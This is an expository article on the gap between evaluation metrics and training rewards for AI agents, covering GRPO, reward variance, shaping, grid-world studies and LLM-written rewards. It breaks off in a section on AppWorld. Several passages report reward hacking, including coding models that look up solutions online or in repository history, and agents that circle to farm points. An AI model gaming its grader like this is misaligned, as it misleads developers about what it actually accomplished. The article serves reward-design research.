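# Using an Agent's Evaluation Score as Its Training Reward

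## How an agent's score becomes a training signal

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It runs a command, clicks a button or searches a document, then reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers judge and compare finished agents using numbers called evaluation metrics, such as the share of tasks completed, the number of tests passed, the points earned on a checklist or the speed of the program the agent writes.

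An agent's evaluation score often also serves as its training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A score that works well for comparing finished agents can still be a poor reward. The measurement-training gap is the difference between what an evaluator learns from a score and what a model learns by training on it.

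For example, an agent might be prompted to fix a bug in a Python repository. The agent opens files, edits them and runs the program. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state of the files, is called a rollout. When the rollout ends, a grader runs the repository's tests and returns a number. The grader is also called a verifier or, if it is a language model, a judge. The model being trained is called the policy, which means a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation.

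A pass/fail reward gives a rollout 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, while a partial-credit reward depends on the share of requirements met. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used partial credit to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model. In that setup, a rollout that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but a rollout that breaks any test of behaviour that already worked scores 0, however many checks it satisfies. A condition that must be met before a rollout can earn any credit is called a gate.

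The word "environment" has no single definition in this field. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026), in *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, built the same environment in six software frameworks and found that in some the term covers little more than a reward function, while in others it includes the tools and the whole conversation loop. NVIDIA's *Environments*, a documentation page for its training software, counts the grader as part of the environment, as does older usage in reinforcement learning. Here, "environment" refers to the tasks, tools and data the agent works with, and the rules for how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The grader is treated separately because several of the most informative experiments hold the environment fixed and change only how the grader turns an attempt into a number.

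### One environment for testing and training

Good tasks are expensive, which is one reason to reuse them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that supply them with environments. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, and one interviewee said a high-quality replica of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. A finished task can be used for reinforcement learning, benchmarking, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example solutions. Most of the demand is for reinforcement learning. An employee of one start-up guessed that such requests outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

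Software also makes it easy to use the same scoring for training and evaluation. NVIDIA's *Gym Integration* describes a server that sends problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, to a training loop and returns a reward for each answer. The same server can then be used to evaluate the trained model. In OpenEnv, an open-source library for building environments, scoring objects are called rubrics. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* recommends using the same rubric for training and evaluation as "one source of truth" about what a good response is.

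Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* advises developers to build the test environment with the same code as the training environment, because if the tools behaved differently in the test, a low score might reflect unfamiliar tools rather than a lack of skill. Hugging Face also advises running the test on held-out episodes, meaning tasks that the model did not train on.

Holding tasks out of training prevents a model from scoring well by memorizing them. It doesn't protect against a flaw in a grader used for both training and evaluation, because exploiting the flaw raises the evaluation score along with the reward.

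The OpenEnv tutorial illustrates such a flaw on a small scale. Its example rubric for a coding task has a gate that gives 0 to any program that does not compile. A program that compiles receives a weighted sum of two reward components: the share of tests passed, with a weight of 0.7, and style, with a weight of 0.3. The style component is 1, or 0.6 if the code contains three line breaks in a row. Python's style guide calls for two blank lines between top-level functions, which means three line breaks in a row, so the rubric penalizes the conventional layout. A program with this layout that passes every test scores 0.88 instead of 1. This hardly matters for evaluation, because most agents use the conventional layout and their ranking barely changes. In training, the effect of the 0.12 penalty depends on how the training rule uses the reward.

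### What the two jobs require

An evaluation compares finished agents. It has to be fair, which is why NVIDIA's *Evaluate* tells users to fix the sampling settings and the number of repeats before comparing models. It also has to rank better agents above worse ones, on average, over many tasks. A single uninformative task does little harm, and a task that every agent fails is useful because it leaves room to measure later progress. Kimi K2.7 Code passed none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line work, before training, but that doesn't mean the benchmark is broken.

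A training reward has to distinguish between one model's attempts at the same task. If every attempt receives the same score, the reward gives no basis for preferring one over another. Barber and Denain report that several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3% before they would train on a task, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The right tasks for training therefore change as the model improves, whereas a benchmark is most useful when its tasks stay the same.

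*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, also distinguishes between graders for filtering and graders for reinforcement learning. A grader that picks examples for imitation must above all reject bad ones, even if it discards some good ones too. A grader for reinforcement learning must rank attempts consistently and give them scores that are far enough apart. If it finds real faults in every attempt and gives uniformly low marks, learning stalls even if every verdict is correct.

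A reward also has to keep measuring what it is meant to measure while a model optimises it. Evaluators usually apply a metric to agents that weren't optimised for it, but using the metric as a reward optimises the agent for it directly.

### The group-relative advantage

Most of the agents discussed in later sections learn by comparison within a group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy makes G attempts at the same task and the grader gives them rewards R₁ to R_G. Write μ for the mean of these rewards and σ for their standard deviation. The group-relative advantage of attempt i, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set it out, is

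Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

The update raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. (Two further parts of GRPO, which limit how far the policy can move, do not change this calculation.)

Suppose four attempts at the bug fix earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the two successful attempts more likely and the two failures less likely.

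Now suppose all four rollouts earn the same reward. Each reward minus the mean is 0, and σ is also 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Mehta and colleagues, whose training method uses the same formula, set the advantage to zero in this case. The group then gives no reward gradient, even though its rollouts take as much computing as any others. This happens whether the four attempts are all perfect or all useless, although a benchmark would report 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

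| Rewards of four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | all zero |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | all zero |

Multiplying every reward in a group by ten multiplies both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages don't change. If a leaderboard counts one task for ten points and another for one, and a team uses those points as GRPO rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weighting. The two tasks then count equally in training whenever the same share of their attempts succeed. To restore the weighting, the team has to apply it after the division or sample the heavier task more often.

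Some developers want this cancellation. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training one model on several kinds of task in a single run, with a different reward function for each kind and normalisation within groups to keep the advantages comparable. This is sensible when the scales of the rewards are arbitrary, but if someone chose a scale to express importance, normalisation discards that information.

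Within a task, cancellation can magnify a minor component of the score, such as the blank lines in the OpenEnv rubric. If all four attempts pass every test and two of them use the conventional layout, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.88 and 0.88, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The 0.12 difference in layout produces as strong an update as the difference between working and broken code. This happens only when the attempts score the same on everything else, but they score the same on the main part of a task more often as the policy gets better at it.

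### From average reward to average success

With a pass/fail reward, the goal of training and the usual benchmark score are closely related. Let p be the probability that the policy solves a given task. An attempt then earns 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

The expected reward, averaged over tasks, is the average success rate. A policy that maximises this average also maximises the expected score on a benchmark with the same grader and the same mix of tasks. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992 that weights each attempt by its raw reward, performs gradient ascent on exactly this average.

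GRPO's objective is slightly different. Davis and Recht show that with pass/fail rewards, and in the limit of large groups, dividing by σ changes the objective from the average of p to the average of 2 arcsin √p. This function increases with p but is steepest near 0 and 1. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a task the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for a task it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues had earlier called this effect a question-level difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

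The two goals can rank the same two policies differently. Suppose one change to a policy raises success on a hard task from 5% to 10%, and another raises success on a medium task from 50% to 56%. The second change scores higher on average success rate (6 points gained against 5), but the first scores higher on the arcsine goal (0.19 against 0.12).

The practical importance of this is less clear. Bay and Yearick took one language model's measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and calculated how the updates would be distributed among the problems. In the large-group limit, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, a common size, the shares were closer, at 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it. The simulation represented each of 6,000 problems as a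 single adjustable probability and did not use a real language model. In it, the hardest quarter of problems reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these rescalings to the plain average. They also point out that a policy flexible enough to solve every task reaches the same optimum under all of them. The choice of rescaling still affects the course of training, and it affects the outcome when a model has to give up success on some tasks to gain it on others.

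### A weak signal

Expected pass/fail reward equals average success, so it is the right target whenever success is what the developer wants. But the policy may succeed too rarely to learn from it. If the policy solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will nearly always contain eight failures, and the update will be zero. Davis and Recht point out that a base model that never produces a correct answer cannot improve by training on correct answers, however sophisticated the algorithm. The problem here is a weak signal. The best policy under the reward is the one the developer wants, but the reward barely distinguishes between the current policy's attempts.

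The clearest theory of how a score becomes a training signal comes from work on reward models, which are graders that a developer trains on human preferences. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it scores the better of two answers higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also considers reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two attempts drawn from the current policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on how far apart they are. A grader could give 1 to a flawless answer, 0 to gibberish, and between 0.50 and 0.52 to everything the policy actually writes, always in the right order. Its accuracy would be perfect, but its reward variance would be close to zero.

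Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the reward's variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. A policy can therefore learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward and faster from a much less accurate one. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and some also assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and in some, training on a proxy reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

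Dividing by σ reduces the problem when rewards differ slightly, because it scales small differences up to the same range as large ones. But it scales up the grader's random errors by the same factor, and it doesn't help when the rewards are equal.

Variance also depends on which model makes the attempts. The same reward can give one model's attempts clearly different scores and another model's attempts all the same score, so Razin and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward without knowing the policy that will train on it. A developer can validate a metric once and publish it, but has to check whether a reward suits each model, and check again as that model changes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further, arguing that accuracy is too coarse a test because it counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, whereas different errors affect training differently.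 For instance, an error on an attempt that the policy never makes doesn't change any update.

### A wrong target

In the opposite failure, the policy can learn to increase its reward, but the policy with the highest reward is not the one the developer wants. The blank-line rule is a trivial case. A more serious one came up in Barber and Denain's interviews. Many solutions to a coding task pass the unit tests, but some make much better engineering decisions than others. Among agents that nobody trained on those tests, passing them may go along with good engineering, and the metric then ranks the agents well. Training on the tests rewards only passing them, so passing them may stop going along with good engineering.

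This observation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people adopt it as a target. In reinforcement learning, this happens most directly through reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Interviewees told Barber and Denain about models that looked up a solution online or searched a repository's history for later versions in which the bug was already fixed. The interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although models had become less prone to it over the preceding year.

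A way to fool the grader can easily go unseen in an evaluation but turn up repeatedly in training. Suppose a model fools the grader this way once in a thousand attempts. The trick will probably not appear in a single run over a benchmark of a hundred tasks, and if it does, it adds one point. The training run of Mehta and colleagues comprised 108 steps of 128 rollouts, or about 13,800 graded attempts, enough for the trick to appear about 14 times even if training did not make it more common. The group-relative advantage also gives more weight to rare successes. If the trick is the only attempt in a group of eight to earn a pass/fail reward, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, against 1 for a success in an evenly split group. Each such update makes the trick a little more frequent, so the total would be higher than 14.

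A training log often shows whether the signal is weak or the target is wrong. If the signal is weak, the reward stays flat and most groups contribute nothing to training, though the same happens when the tasks are impossible. If the target is wrong, the reward rises while an independent measure that uses a different grader stays level or falls. A team that tests its agent only with the training grader, even on new tasks, will see the reward rise but can't tell that the agent isn't improving by other measures.

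## Games and grid worlds: training on the score itself

Training an agent in a small simulated world takes so little compute that researchers can try thousands of rewards and judge every resulting agent by the same metric. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) did this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, using a grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. Many of the rewards they tried produced agents that scored higher on the metric than agents trained on the metric itself.

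The world is a six-by-six grid, with walls that divide it into four connected rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating ends its hunger for one time step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The positions of food and water vary between runs but stay fixed for an agent's 75,000-step life.

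The evaluation metric, which Singh and colleagues call fitness, rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to it directly, although an agent that never drinks soon stops eating. The obvious reward is the metric itself, with a positive number for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Singh and colleagues compared rewards of this kind with others in a set of 3,240, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

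| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The reason lies in the agent's learning method, Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. Each number estimates the total reward that will follow the action. Later rewards count for less because the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is 0.99. After each step, the agent updates the number for the action it just took, using the reward it received and the highest number for its new situation.

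Information about a meal therefore moves back through the table one step at a time, so the agent has to eat many times before the table reflects the value of a drink taken many steps earlier in a different corner. Under the best reward, a hungry agent receives −0.05 per step while it is thirsty and −0.01 while it isn't, so drinking raises its reward at once. Every reward that beat the best metric-based one penalised thirst in this way, and performance peaked when the difference between the two penalties was 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they made drinking so attractive that it didn't eat often enough.

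The small negative numbers also help the agent explore. The values in its table of actions start close to 0. If every hungry step gets a slightly negative reward, the values of actions it has tried fall below those of actions it hasn't, so it tries something new. A reward that is never negative can't have this effect, and Singh and colleagues suspect this is why the plain version of the metric did very poorly. A metric-based reward with a negative number for hungry steps did better, even though both have the same best policy.

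### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues turned this finding into a definition. Let A be a learning agent, R the set of rewards it could train on, P a distribution over environments and F the evaluation metric. When A trains on reward r in environment M, the result is a history h, which records everything the agent does in its life. The optimal reward is

r⋆ = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

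The optimal reward is the one that gives the agent the highest average score on the metric. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the search for this reward the optimal reward problem.

The set R includes the metric itself, so the optimal reward cannot do worse than the metric. The learner A is part of the formula, so a reward that is optimal for one learner may not be optimal for another. In the grid world, F scores the whole history, including early mistakes, so the score depends on how fast the agent learns as well as on its final policy.

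An agent rewarded with its evaluation score can score far lower than one given a different reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues built a grid of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the agent can see it only when standing on the same square. The agent plans well but doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded for the number of worms it ate got about 1 worm on average, while an agent that moved at random got about 61. The agent rewarded only for eating predicted food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the agent had not taken recently in that position. With this reward, the agent ate about 409 worms.

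Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether such gains come from the learner's limits. They let the agent see the worm and varied how many moves ahead it could plan. Planning eight moves ahead was always enough to reach a worm in this world, so an agent that planned at least that far behaved optimally when its reward was the metric, and no other reward could improve on it. When the agent planned fewer moves ahead, a different reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two more moves ahead would have.

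Improving the learner can also help more than improving the reward. In the hidden-worm version, Sorg and colleagues measured 0.075 worms per step for the forgetful agent with its best reward, and 0.115 for an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Singh and colleagues could search their whole set of rewards by computer, but most developers adjust a reward by hand, train an agent, look at the result and adjust again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They warn that this can overfit a reward to one learning set-up, meaning that some other reward does worse in that set-up but better across the wider range of set-ups.

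They tested this in a modified Hungry-Thirsty world, with episodes of 200 steps and the number of steps without hunger as the metric. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' total score on the metric during training. Then they changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11, so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another.

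Some of this is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor changes which behavior earns the most reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, one of the three tested, a meal ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of a meal now. That explanation doesn't cover the learning rate, which affects only how the agent learns. With ten agents per reward, the rankings are also somewhat noisy, but Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times and the differences remained.

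They then compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards. One reward led to about 232,000 steps without hunger during training with DDQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, but only 107 steps with A2C. The plain metric was the best of the 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms, A2C and PPO, the method from which GRPO descends.

Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes a reward using one algorithm and then tests a second with the same reward, the second may do worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it.

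In the second half of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to produce the best agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain metric, yet 97% of the participants added something to it. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had discarded beat their final choice by 20,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible million, with any one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad. Also, the participants' task was to train one good agent, which doesn't require a reward that works with other algorithms. Still, some losses were large.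 One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN for one that scored about 1,000.

More seriously, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, even though the ranking of situations looks reasonable. Going for food is risky. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller grid that most participants used, the agent gets there without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and each thirsty step on the way back earns −1.

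Booth and colleagues trace most of these errors to participants rating how good each situation was, whereas a learner adds up rewards over time. In written comments, 83% of participants described rating situations this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation at all. Rating situations is a kind of evaluation, so this is a small human version of the measurement-training gap. The study covers a single toy world, and designers may get more or less warning in real tasks.

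### Bonuses that cancel

A bonus for intermediate progress is called a shaping reward. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that never changes the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, shows how other forms can change it, using the example of a bicycle on a short track. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back costs 1, so each back-and-forth gains 1 point. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

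Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The solution is to charge for moving back exactly what the agent earned by moving forward. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

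F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the bicycle track, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. With no discounting (γ = 1), a move forward gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back gives −1 − 3 = −4. Moving forward and then back gives a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping.

The same cancellation happens over a whole rollout. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

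[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot change. Klassen gives the proof in terms of action values. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. This is true under any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

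The guarantee is relative to the original reward, so if that reward sets the wrong target, shaping preserves it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there, but this is what the agent is trying to learn, so designers use an estimate such as the distance to the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive than ordinary bonuses to the size the designer chose for them.

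Wiewiora (2011) proved that for Q-learning, this kind of shaping has the same effect on the updates as starting the table with different values. It gives the agent a head start that gradually fades with further learning, so it can't make up for a permanent limitation. The forgetful worm-eating agent needed a lasting reason to explore, and Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward can't provide one.

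When language-model agents are trained with GRPO, all the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so a potential-based bonus whose potential ends at 0 adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every total reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, so a group whose rewards were all equal still gives no training signal. Such a bonus can help only if the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

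If the designer doesn't set the final potential to 0, the total also includes Φ(sₙ), which can differ between rollouts. If Φ is the share of a task's checks that currently pass, this term gives partial credit. It can then provide a training signal in a group whose rollouts all got the same score, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

### Two games

DQN, a program DeepMind introduced in 2013, learned to play Atari games from screen images. Its developers judged it by the points it scored but trained it on clipped rewards, in which any gain in points counted as +1 and any loss as −1. Clipping let them use the same learning settings for every game, even though points come in tens in some games and in thousands in others.

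Researchers wanted agents to maximize the raw score, but its scale didn't suit the learner. Clipping the rewards fixed the scale but removed differences in their size. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and the fourth ghost in a chase is worth 1,600, but both count as 1 after clipping. The policy that collects the most clipped reward may therefore chase fewer ghosts than the one with the highest score. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can cause a similar problem.

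OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent for which the game's score was the wrong training target. In the game, CoastRunners, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning agents. The agent it trained found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

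The signal here was strong, and the agent learned from it very well. The score had probably been a fair measure of human players, who wanted to finish anyway and picked up points on the way. Once an agent trained on the score alone, the score stopped being a fair measure. The benchmark used the same score, so it would have ranked the circling boat above the people who finished.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus adds up to 0 around any closed loop, but here the agent earned points for hitting three more targets on each trip around the lagoon, so circling kept raising its score. DeepMind's description makes the problem sound easier to fix than it was, because in OpenAI's account the points were the whole reward. Making them potential-based would have removed the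 gain from circling but left the agent with no reason to finish the race, so someone would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

### Rewards written by language models

Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to design reward functions by trial and error. As Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, the model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains an agent on each one. The system keeps the best function, and the model revises it using statistics about its components. One of Eureka's baselines, labelled "sparse", instead trains directly on the evaluation measure.

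Lee and colleagues tested a similar baseline, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, alongside more detailed rewards written by people. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, agents with machine-written rewards succeeded much more often than agents with human-designed ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RF-Agent* that a metric can also be hard to learn from because it covers only one of a task's many aspects, such as speed.

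A reward written by a language model can also go wrong, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in a set of grid worlds (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*). In one of these, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model's reward for the 8×8 version included a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty forward steps added a full point wherever they led. Like the boat, the agent went in circles and collected a high reward, but it solved the task only about 5% of the time.

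The wider results show when adding to the task's own reward was worth the risk. Each number is the average success rate over ten training runs, in per cent:

| Task | Task reward only | Machine-written, one attempt | Machine-written, revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
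| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On the small DoorKey grid, the plain task reward was enough to train the agent, and a first attempt at improving the reward hurt performance. On the larger grid, the agent learned almost nothing from the same reward, because an untrained agent rarely gets the key, opens the door and reaches the goal by chance. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the plain reward worked better than every alternative.

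The revised rewards came from a debugging procedure. After a short trial run, a program checks for known symptoms of a bad reward and reports them to the language model, which rewrites the code. One rule flags a run if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%, the pattern of the circling agent. The rule can't always distinguish a cheating agent from one that is earning bonuses legitimately but hasn't finished the task yet. In a small test on KeyCorridor, with three runs per condition, removing the rule raised success from 71% to 100%.

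It is also unclear how much the diagnosis contributes. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the reward and success figures and asked for a better reward, KeyCorridor success was 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the particular run, raised it to 70.7%. The full procedure reached 86.7%, but the runs varied so much that the gain over 70.7% could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, the first attempt also got the list and a complete description of the environment. After correction for multiple testing, none of the six tests in that comparison showed a reliable benefit from revision.

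Gao and colleagues' RF-Agent addresses a version of the optimal reward problem in which the reward is a piece of code and the goal is the highest evaluation score after a fixed amount of training. Eureka keeps only the best candidate from each round, whereas RF-Agent stores every reward it has tried in a tree and can return to an earlier branch. On difficult tasks, the weak-signal problem also affects the search for a reward. The first rewards often lead to agents that score close to 0, so the scores can't be used to tell which reward is worth developing. RF-Agent therefore also asks the language model to estimate how likely each reward is to produce an expert agent, and relies on this estimate less as the search goes on.

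A search that picks rewards by their evaluation scores still optimises the metric, though less directly than training on it would. It does not select for anything the metric omits. Lee and colleagues found an example in a task where a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The success check measured only where the package ended up. Eureka produced a reward that taught the robot to throw the package, and its statistics did not reveal the problem.

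Their own system, Reward Design Agent, adds a model that reviews videos of the trained robot. The model splits the instruction into steps, scores each step and explains the failures. The system then uses these comments to revise the reward. On four humanoid tasks, the resulting agents followed the instructions better than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. The evidence that they followed instructions better is weaker than the evidence on success, because it comes from a second language model that also rated videos. Reward Design Agent had used similar ratings to select its rewards, and Eureka had not.

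## Coding and app-operating agents: pass/fail reward against partial credit

Benchmarks for agents that write code or operate apps usually count a task as solved only if every test passes. A developer who trains on such tasks can keep this pass/fail rule as the reward or give partial credit. Partial credit makes it possible to distinguish between failed attempts, but it also rewards work that doesn't solve the task. In September and October 2026, two teams reported large gains after making opposite choices.

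### How often a group is silent

Suppose a policy makes n attempts at a task and each succeeds independently with probability p. Under a pass/fail reward, the group-relative advantages are all zero unless the group contains at least one success and one failure. All n attempts succeed with probability pⁿ, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of an informative group, with both outcomes in it, is therefore

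P(informative) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Any other group is silent, meaning that it gives no reward gradient. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, apply the formula to a hard task that the policy solves 5% of the time. Eight attempts all fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so only 34% of groups are informative. With 32 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 19%, and 81% of groups are informative. The table gives the share of informative groups for other success rates:

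| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetrical, so it gives the same figures for a task the policy solves 95% of the time as for one it solves 5% of the time.

On a hard task, even the informative groups (those with both successes and failures) give a poor signal. If k of the n attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure has −√(k/(n − k)). If seven of eight attempts fail, each failure gets −0.38, and the lone success has as much weight as all seven failures together. The update reinforces everything the agent did in the successful attempt, including lucky guesses and pointless steps, because the group has no second success to compare it with. At a 5% success rate, 83% of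 informative groups of eight contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of informative groups of 32.

Larger groups don't produce more successes per attempt. Four groups of eight together have the same 81% chance of containing at least one success as one group of 32. If a team quadruples the group size and changes nothing else, it also quadruples the number of attempts, so either change could explain a better result.

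### CANOPY: the same rule with more attempts

Pu and colleagues trained an agent for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. The agent writes Python code that calls the apps, reads the output and continues, often for dozens of turns. Unit tests then check the result, and the task counts as complete only if every test passes.

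*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) trained an AppWorld agent using the share of tests passed as the reward, and left out the hardest tasks. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) also uses this reward for AppWorld. An attempt that passes 3 of 4 tests earns 0.75 in training but counts as a failure in the evaluation.

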